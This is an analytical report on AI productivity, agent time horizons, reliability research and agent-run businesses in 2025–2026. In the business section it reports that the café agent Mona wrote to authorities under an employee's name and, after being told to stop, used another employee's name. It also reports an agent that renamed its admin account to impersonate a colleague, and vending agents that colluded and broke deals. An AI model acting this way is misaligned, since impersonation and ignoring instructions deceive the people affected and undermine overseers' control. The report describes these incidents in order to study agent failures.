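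Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. To check that people don't just adopt new tools when they are busy, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Activity also jumped after people adopted those tools, but most or all of that increase disappeared within weeks, while the increase from AI lasted.

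Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data can't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may lie.

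### How a large gain in one stage becomes a small gain overall

Suppose that coding takes up 40% of a project, and that design, review, testing and meetings take up the rest. AI makes coding five times faster and changes nothing else. Coding now takes 8% of the project's original time, and the other work still takes 60%, so the project takes 68% as long as before. In general, if a stage takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, then

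new time = (1 − s) + s / k

| Speed of coding | Time for the project | Projects finished in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 80% | 1.25 times as many |
| 5 times faster | 68% | 1.47 times as many |
| 10 times faster | 64% | 1.56 times as many |
| Instant | 60% | 1.67 times as many |

Coding took 40% of the project's time, so even instant coding would leave the other 60%. Once coding is five times faster, doubling its speed again would save only another 4% of the original time, while making everything else 25% faster would save 12%.

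Software passes through several stages, so the gain can shrink several times. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output rises by a factor

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the output of the previous one, and ρ depends on how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the data are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. This value of ρ means that output and effort are poor substitutes, so giving reviewers more code doesn't make up for a lack of time to review it.

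Autocomplete, the earliest of the AI tools, suggests code as a person types and helps only with writing, so it gives the cleanest illustration. Developers who adopted it changed 228% more lines of code. If we put that into the formula and repeat the calculation for each later stage, we get the last column:

| Stage | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
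| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The close match isn't strong evidence for the model, because its two parameters were chosen to fit these five results. Even if AI supplied unlimited code, the model predicts only about 9% more releases, because people at the later stages are already the constraint. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap between code written and software released may narrow as AI takes on more of the process.

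People can also loosen a bottleneck by changing how they spend their time, which the formula ignores. In a personal note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) considers a report that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and can partly substitute code for other work, a standard economic model implies that their total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code.

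Kwa's rough estimate is 2.5 times, but some of his colleagues disagree. The extra code may be worth less than the old code. AI tends to use more lines for the same job, and correcting for that alone could lower his estimate to about two. People also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing the links between tasks in a project, and some may write more code because it has become fun.

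### Why the world looks little changed

In a July post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith, who thinks superintelligence is already here, admitted that most people still lead much the same lives. They commute, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck. AI had not significantly disrupted employment, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions. Anthropic's filing contains good examples. Franzen reports that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with agents. Planning is slow too. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, points out that organisations that made their AI plans before the winter of 2025 were planning for systems that could do about two hours of work and often got it wrong.

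Narayanan and Kapoor built their account of AI as a normal technology around this kind of delay. They argue that AI changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, as happened with electricity. The large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s likewise paid off only once companies had reorganised their work and trained their staff, as He and colleagues recall.

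The word "normal" can make this view sound more dismissive than it is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked and on open-ended ones. Their disagreement with people who expect rapid upheaval is therefore now mostly about what happens after a model becomes capable.

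The output studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the revenue figures are harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is very fast adoption by any historical standard. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that companies buy a technology quickly but take much longer to reorganise around it. The software company that spent twenty times as much on Claude Code without producing even twice as much fits that answer well.

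François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, has a more radical explanation. In a series of posts in March, quoted by Noahpinion, he argued that intelligence is a measure of how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and that this efficiency, unlike height, has a maximum. He compared improving it to "making the ball rounder", which hardly matters beyond a certain point. Machines also have speed and perfect memory, but Chollet thinks people can get most of that from notes, computers and other tools.

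The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between the facts we have, which is very powerful in mathematics and coding, but can't produce new facts without observation or experiment. For example, reasoning alone can't establish how a new drug affects patients if no patient has taken it.

Chollet may be right about the ceiling, but that can't explain why AI has changed so little so far. Even if nothing could ever reason better than a human expert, a cheap and plentiful supply of expert-level work should raise output a great deal. Something else must be limiting its effect, such as the bottlenecks in software. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the idea that people with good tools can already do most of what AI can. Mathematicians had computers, libraries and each other, and still hadn't settled the Jacobian conjecture in the 87 years before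 an AI model disproved it. Chollet could reply that they would have got there eventually, but employers pay for work done this year, so AI's speed matters regardless of any difference in intelligence.

Smith's reply to Chollet on Noahpinion is similar. He accepts that intelligence may have diminishing returns, and argues that AI can still transform the economy through copying, speed and scale:

- Nobody can quickly increase the number of skilled people, but companies can build more data centres and run more copies of a model.
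- A great deal of industrial skill consists of small tricks spread among many workers, as at Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. AI with enough sensors could record such tricks and rapidly suggest improvements.
- Some natural and social processes may follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, which AI could use anyway, as it does with language.

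The argument from copying is the strongest of these, but it works only for tasks that AI can finish. More copies of a coding model don't help a company that has too few people to review the code. The Zeiss example is speculative. AI may generate a thousand changes to a production line in an afternoon, but somebody still has to try them on real machines, which is Sosin's point about reality. Smith's claim about hidden patterns is even more speculative, since nobody knows how many such patterns exist.

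### Do slow effects count against high capability?

The lack of visible change in the world is only weak evidence that AI isn't very capable, though people often cite it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world would look little changed by now if AI were only moderately capable, and a 60% chance if it were highly capable, because adoption takes time. If we started with even odds, seeing little change would move us only to 60:40 in favour of moderate capability.

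The studies of programmers are more informative because the programmers had already adopted AI, so slow adoption in the ordinary sense can't explain why they wrote so much more code but released only slightly more software. The important question is why people were still doing the later stages of the work.

In some cases, people were doing stages of the work out of habit. At He and colleagues' company, the share of code changes that had to be undone didn't rise after AI took over most of the review, so people may not have needed to do all the reviewing they did before. In other cases, more capable AI wouldn't help much, because people have only so many hours for using apps and a better programmer can't give them more. But some stages still need people because AI does them badly, such as deciding what to build and noticing that a plausible design is wrong. The small gains in these cases are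 evidence against AI's capability.

Every, the media and software company, thinks this need for people will last because when AI makes competent work cheap, people produce more of it, and companies need experts to choose, correct and improve it. Every sells AI products that people use alongside their own work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some of its evidence is specific. In one week in May, an AI agent took part in 65% of its 202 customer-service conversations and closed 81 without a human. The company still employed people to handle the complicated cases and improve the agent.

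The slow effects are little evidence against the claim that AI outperforms people at a great deal of mental work, because an excellent programmer surrounded by slow colleagues also releases little software. They are stronger evidence against the claim that AI is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually every field would also review, plan and choose products better than they do, so a company with unlimited access to it would need people's abilities at few stages of its work. Neither Every nor the company that doubled its pull requests was in that position.

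## Agents that work unattended (2025 to 2026)

AI saves the most labour when nobody has to watch it work. A programmer who reads everything an agent writes can finish only as much as they can read, however fast the agent is. Leaving the agent unattended removes that limit, but then people don't catch its mistakes until the work ends, and they may still miss them.

A long 50% time horizon isn't enough for unattended work, because at that task length the agent fails as often as it succeeds. An employer needs to know the task length at which the agent succeeds 95% or 99% of the time. METR has too few tasks to measure such horizons directly, so researchers estimate them from how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For the same agent, two reasonable methods give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17.

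### A constant chance of failure

The simplest method comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who published *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* in May 2025. Ord used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients, machines or radioactive atoms last. He assumed that an agent's hazard rate, which is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given that it hasn't failed so far, stays the same throughout the task.

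Suppose an agent has a chance q of getting through each hour of a task, counting in human time as usual. Its chance of getting through two hours is q × q, and its chance of getting through t hours is q^t. If its 50% horizon is h hours, q^h must equal one half, so the chance of completing a task of t hours is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The horizon therefore works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Each time a task gets longer by another h hours, the agent's chance of success halves. For the horizon at any other success rate p, we set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

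t = h × log(p) / log(1/2)

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, METR's minimum for Mythos Preview, would have a 95.8% chance of getting through each hour. Its 80% horizon would be 0.322 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or about 5.2 hours, and its 99% horizon would be 0.0145 times as long (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5), or about 14 minutes.

The formula also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, all of which an agent has to get right, and that agents at the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

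AI systems would then become highly reliable at tasks of a given length long after they first succeed at half of them. Ord calculated that with a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. With a four-month doubling time, those delays would be roughly seven months and two years.

Ord's curve, which assumes a constant hazard rate, fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. But it didn't fit the human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

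### A falling chance of failure

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change during a task. This is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to predict when parts will fail:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale and k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for young children, whose risk of death is highest in infancy.

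Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better, as Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

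On the new curve, the horizon at a success rate p is

t = h × [log(p) / log(1/2)]^(1/k)

Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most AI models. With that value, our agent's 80% horizon falls from 5.2 hours to 2.4, and its 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to 50 seconds. Many of its failures now come near the start of a task, so even short tasks are risky. But once the agent has got past the start it is less likely to fail, so it does better than Ord's first curve on tasks longer than 16 hours:

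| Task length | Success with constant hazard (k = 1) | Success with falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

We shouldn't put much weight on the 50-second estimate. If k is 0.9, at the top of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes. METR's logistic curve also fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each curve was the better fit for seven. The curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates but differ where failures are rare. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228. Ord slightly prefers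 the Weibull curve but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

More worryingly, k hasn't improved. Newer and larger models have a lower hazard at every point in a task, which lengthens their horizons, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its k. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon was only average. The fit gave it an ordinary k, which puzzled him. METR's February figures for Opus 4.6 show a wider gap, with an 80% horizon 14 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of about 0.43. If newer models are like Opus 4.6, a 16-hour agent's 80% horizon is closer to one hour than to 2.4.

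### Does the hazard fall, or are some tasks just easier?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that curves like these can't establish that an agent becomes safer as it works, because they compare different tasks rather than following one task from beginning to end.

A researcher who looked only at average success rates could think that an agent's hazard falls as it works, even if it is constant on every task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 64 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and four hours on the rest. Averaged over both kinds, it completes 45% of 16-hour tasks. A single constant hazard across all tasks would then predict 20% at 32 hours, but the agent completes 36%, because nearly all of its successes at that length are on tasks that suit it.

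Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao shows that if tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 is consistent with a true k, within each task, of 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard could even rise as the agent works. In one simulation, Zhao gave each task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty from task to task, and the fitted k was 0.53.

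Repeating each task helps to separate the explanations. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at an eight-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a 16-hour task of the same kind, since the agent has to get through 16 hours either way. In general, under Zhao's assumptions, the chance that r attempts at a task all succeed is

S(r^(1/k) × t)

where S is the curve for single attempts and k is now the true value within a task. So the length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon if k is 1, and more than four times shorter if the hazard falls. Zhao cites measurements on METR's data that put it only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. That corresponds to a k of about 1.6, a hazard that rises.

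This isn't conclusive either. It assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as the same hour would be on its own. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments, using two openly available reasoning models and a task whose steps a program can check. The assumption failed in all four. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps hadn't changed. This was mostly because the longer version also gave the models longer lists to look things up in. The tasks were artificial, so we can't say how badly the assumption fails on METR's tasks.

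Recent data from Google suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on which task it is given. In September 2026 the company published a new version of its Android programming test, in which each agent attempts 30 tasks five times each. According to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first, passing on 28% of its attempts. It passed six tasks every time, failed 19 every time and had mixed results on the other five. If it had had the same 28% chance on every task, we would expect all five attempts to have the same result on about six tasks, rather than the 25 observed.

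An employer who assigns tasks at random gets the same success rate whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects how the employer should deal with failures. If the hazard really falls, the best time to check on an agent is early, and leaving it alone after that is fairly safe. If the hazard rises, an agent that has done well so far still needs checking later. If the main difference is between tasks, choosing the right tasks matters more than when to check.

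### What goes wrong in long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which an agent got stuck while working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

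The team examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically appeared about a fifth of the way into the run, but its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the agents had already seen evidence that contradicted the mistake, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. Restarting the agent from just before the error would have prevented the failure in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, it would have followed the same bad plan again.

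These numbers make agents look more helpless than they are. The team studied only failures, so runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and fixed it aren't in the sample. It also recorded the earliest relevant error in each run, which makes errors look early, and it relied on Claude for the labelling. Still, the agent that thought it had written to Alex Turner used up its whole run unattended, when a supervisor could have stopped it after a minute or two.

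In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of task length by adding steps to tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, and bad planning and forgotten instructions caused a larger share of failures. A robot agent that could reliably move one coloured cube might fail completely when it had to make three moves in a row.

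*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured accuracy within long runs and found that it fell from 58% per step in the first third to 44% in the last third. This is direct evidence that the hazard (the chance of error at each step) rises during a run. But the tasks were artificial and the models were as old as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

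### Has reliability improved?

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't tell an employer whether an agent will behave the same way tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way each time it does the same task.
- Robustness: it still works if a tool fails or someone words the request differently.
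- Predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety: its failures do limited damage.

They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using 12 measures of these requirements. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines the first three requirements. They reported safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

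This is a good reason not to treat a rising success rate as proof that agents need less supervision. But the way Rabanser and colleagues score reliability makes progress look slower than an employer would judge it to be. They calculate the consistency of results on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time has therefore become less consistent, though nobody would prefer the old one. They designed the measure this way so that it wouldn't simply repeat the accuracy score. For an employer, the more useful figure is how many tasks an agent completes on every attempt, and by that standard Astra managed six of Google's 30.

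### Longer runs with feedback

In July 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported a result that seems to contradict all this. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents at least 12 hours to work on each of 134 demanding tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. Human experts had put an average of 57 hours into each task. The agents' average score across all the tasks kept rising over these long runs, and it was still rising in smaller experiments that lasted 28 and 72 hours.

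The average score followed a smooth curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is now the time the agent has been running, S_max is the highest score it would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β is how suddenly the improvement comes. For five models, the first six and a half hours of data were enough to predict the rest of the 12 hours closely. Newer models also improved faster within a run, and ByteDance estimates that this speed of learning doubles about every three months.

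Two features of the experiment explain most of the conflict. ByteDance plots each agent's best score so far, which can't go down. An agent that solves half of a problem and then ruins its work therefore keeps the credit, even though an employer would receive the ruined work. The agents could also submit their work to a hidden judge throughout the experiment, learn how well it did and try again, as a programmer does with a set of tests.

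However, agents that worked continuously did better than agents that started afresh several times, even though both kinds keep their best score. So the scoring doesn't fully explain the result, and the continuous agents were building on what they had learned earlier in the run. Long runs don't inevitably ruin an agent's work, provided that it gets feedback when the work is wrong.

An unattended agent can therefore do well over many hours if it can run tests or submit its work to a checker. An agent that orders tomatoes for a café each morning doesn't receive a score for its order.

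### Agents in business

Several experiments have put agents in charge of a whole business or project. In Vending-Bench 2, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

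Agents start the simulation with $500. Wiblin reports that the best finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 by July 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000. The simulation rewards some odd tactics, such as talking suppliers down until the stock is almost free and selling only high-margin items like family-sized bags of crisps. Models have also become less willing to use cut-throat tactics, which lowers the scores of some recent ones. But Wiblin says the main problem is that they don't step back and work out how to win, as a sensible person would.

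In August, Andon Labs published a version in which three agents competed and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Because the agents were competing, this balance isn't a fair measure of progress since July, but it is still far below what Andon Labs expects a person working alone to reach.

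The AI Village gives agents real projects, such as raising money or organising an event. Wiblin lists their main achievements over one to two years:

| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | $2,000 |
| Hold an event in a San Francisco park | 23 people came |
| Sell merchandise | $200 in sales |
| Recruit people for an experiment | 39 participants |
| Start a newsletter | 98 subscribers |

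In the early days the agents often forgot what they were doing and needed people to step in before they could achieve anything. By mid-2026 they were much better, but still spent too much time planning and too little acting. The models and the projects changed along the way, so the table doesn't measure how fast the agents improved.

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and had Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manage nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Wiblin reports that in its first two months the café made $10,378 in sales and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, which suggests that Mona spent roughly $26,000.

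Mona did much of the job. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, applied for outdoor seating and, on most days, ordered the right supplies, but it also made strange mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the baristas displayed the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins.

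The losses alone are weak evidence, because a new café has start-up costs, Stockholm has plenty of competitors, and no human manager ran a similar café for comparison. Andon Labs also says that the café is a test of how agents fail, not a commercial venture. The mistakes are better evidence, because a new human manager would know whether the café had a stove. The baristas told Mona when they noticed something wrong, so it wasn't fully unattended, and the café would presumably have done worse if they had carried out every instruction.

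An agent called Luna, which uses Claude, had a similar record running Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. In about three months, the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the shop's bathroom and put the extras up for sale.

Agents also took actions in 2026 that nobody had approved. Mona, for example, wrote to the licensing authorities under one employee's name and, after Andon Labs told it to stop, used another employee's name.

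In Wiblin's view, AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this kind of work. That is a good description of the record up to July. If either business had begun to make a steady profit against human competitors, that would have been much stronger evidence that an agent can do a whole job.

### Office projects

Running a café is an unusual test for a language model because the model can't see most of what matters. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, is closer to the work that companies want to hand over. Its 91 tasks come from four simulated projects, each several weeks long, in data science, product management, banking operations and industrial strategy. The agent has to find what it needs in nearly 2,000 files, which contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of them contradict each other.

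Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the best-performing model, met every requirement on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

Weaker models often missed important files or produced nothing usable. Stronger ones usually produced a finished document that left something out, such as a condition mentioned only in an email. The best group of models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the instructions and about 40% of those that required at least five other files.

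The 3% score is harsh. If a task had 20 separate requirements and an agent had a 90% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only 12% of the time, although a manager might be happy with most of its work. Artificial Analysis also gave no human score, and professionals would surely miss some requirements too. Even so, a person who left Fable 5 alone with these tasks would nearly always have had something to correct.

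Although the projects last for weeks, agents start each task without their own earlier work, and the leading agents take roughly 20 minutes per task. The low score therefore comes from agents missing requirements within a single short run, rather than losing track of the work after days. A longer time horizon on software tasks wouldn't necessarily fix this.

Newer models have done better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard in December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from September scored 1811, compared with 1653 for Claude Opus 5 from July. These ratings mainly compare models with one another, so we can't convert the 158-point gain into a share of tasks completed.

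### Can models work for a full day on their own?

Schrittwieser predicted that by mid-2026 models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day. The agents in EdgeBench showed that merely running for that long is easy, so we should judge the forecast by the work completed.

On the weak reading, the prediction means that an agent succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. This came true on schedule for the well-specified software tasks that METR uses, as Mythos Preview's result in May confirmed.

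On the strong reading, the agent does a day's work that nobody needs to check. How long a horizon this requires depends on how many bad days an employer will accept. The two hazard curves give these figures:

| Success rate on an eight-hour task | 50% horizon needed if hazard is constant | 50% horizon needed if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 hours | 53 hours |
| 90% | 53 hours | 185 hours |
| 95% | 108 hours | 613 hours |
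| 99% | 552 hours | 9,280 hours |

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete between 63% and 71% of eight-hour tasks, so it would fail on one or two days in every working week. An agent with a 55-hour horizon, the top of METR's margin of error for Mythos Preview, would complete between 80% and 90%. Completing 99% would require a horizon of at least 14 working weeks, far longer than any estimate for that model.

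The forecast was therefore wrong on the strong reading, and the record of agents in real use supports the same conclusion. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and the agents that ran shops, sold merchandise and wrote reports for imaginary managers made mistakes that somebody had to catch. People make mistakes too, and companies don't check everything their staff do. But employees usually know when they are stuck and can ask for help, while the agent waiting for Alex Turner did not detect that it was stuck.

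Models have improved since mid-2026, and nobody has a good estimate of the best horizon in December. Cotra guessed in March that it would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If it has, the two curves imply a success rate of between 86% and 95% on an eight-hour software task, or one failed workday in every seven to 18. A company might accept that for some jobs, particularly if failures did little damage and were easy to spot, but someone would still need to check the work.

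The exception is work that a computer can check. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in the proof-checking language Lean, for example, Lean rejects any wrong step, so nobody has to trust the agent or follow its reasoning line by line. An agent can already work on tasks like that for a day or longer without supervision, because a failed attempt wastes only computing power and a successful one can be verified automatically.

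## Whether the slope will last (late 2026)

Nobody could trust the agents of 2026 to do a day's ordinary work unsupervised, but a longer time horizon would make them more reliable at it. If the horizon keeps doubling every few months, that may happen soon. We can't tell from METR's chart whether the doubling will continue, because exponential curves and S-curves look almost the same early on.

Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months. If it follows a standard S-curve with a ceiling of C hours, its length after m months is

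H = C / (1 + (C − 1) × 2^(−m/4))

| Time | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 hours | 7.9 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 39 hours | 60 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 84 hours | 339 hours | 512 hours |
| 4 years | 98 hours | 804 hours | 4,096 hours |

After a year, no measurement of AI could tell these curves apart. Even after two years, the gap between them, 39 hours versus 64, is narrower than METR's interval for Mythos Preview, which runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The low ceiling becomes obvious only in the third year, when the horizon is already most of the way to it.

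METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a fair reason not to fit one, but there would also have been no sign of slowing shortly before a slowdown.

A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves, each starting as the last one levels off. According to Newport, AI companies moved to post-training when pre-training began to bring smaller gains. Such a trend lasts as long as people keep finding new methods. Either way, a forecast has to be based on what causes the growth.

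### Where the curve leads if it continues

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away from 16. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 7 doublings away. The table gives the number of months after March 2026 at two of METR's doubling times, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and seven months for the whole period since 2019:

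| Horizon in March 2026 | One month of work, doubling every 4.3 months | One month of work, doubling every 7 months | One year of work, doubling every 4.3 months | One year of work, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 18 | 30 | 34 | 55 |
| 16 hours | 15 | 24 | 30 | 49 |
| 55 hours | 7 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the faster trend reaches a month of work in mid-2027 and a year in September 2028. The slower trend reaches those points in March 2028 and April 2030. On the faster trend, the margin of error in the starting horizon can shift the one-month date by almost a year. If the true horizon was 55 hours and that trend held, AI passed the one-month mark in October 2026. If it was 8.5 hours, AI will pass it around September 2027.

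The date when AI systems reach a year-long horizon depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Switching from the faster trend to the slower one delays that date by 19 months, while moving the starting point from one end of its interval to the other shifts it by 12 months on the faster trend.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, make similar projections to study whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. They estimate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, which gives almost the same dates from the same starting point. This isn't independent confirmation, because they use METR's data. They call the result "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching", and say in advance that a longer doubling time would count against their claim about how AI's ability is rising.

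Errors in the human completion times affect the forecast dates less than the doubling time does. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move every date by five months on the faster trend or eight months on the slower one.

The larger uncertainty is whether tasks keep getting harder at the same pace as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that one tenfold increase in task length can be much harder for an AI than another, and METR's January suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 might therefore be much easier or much harder than the last tenfold increase.

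### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about causes comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

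METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised by any value from about 1.3 to 3, a range that includes the lower figure.

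The causes of the faster progress matter more than its exact rate for predicting how long it will last. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's help would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

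A speed-up that comes from AI could strengthen as AI improves, whereas one that came from buying chips faster would end when the money or the chips ran out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

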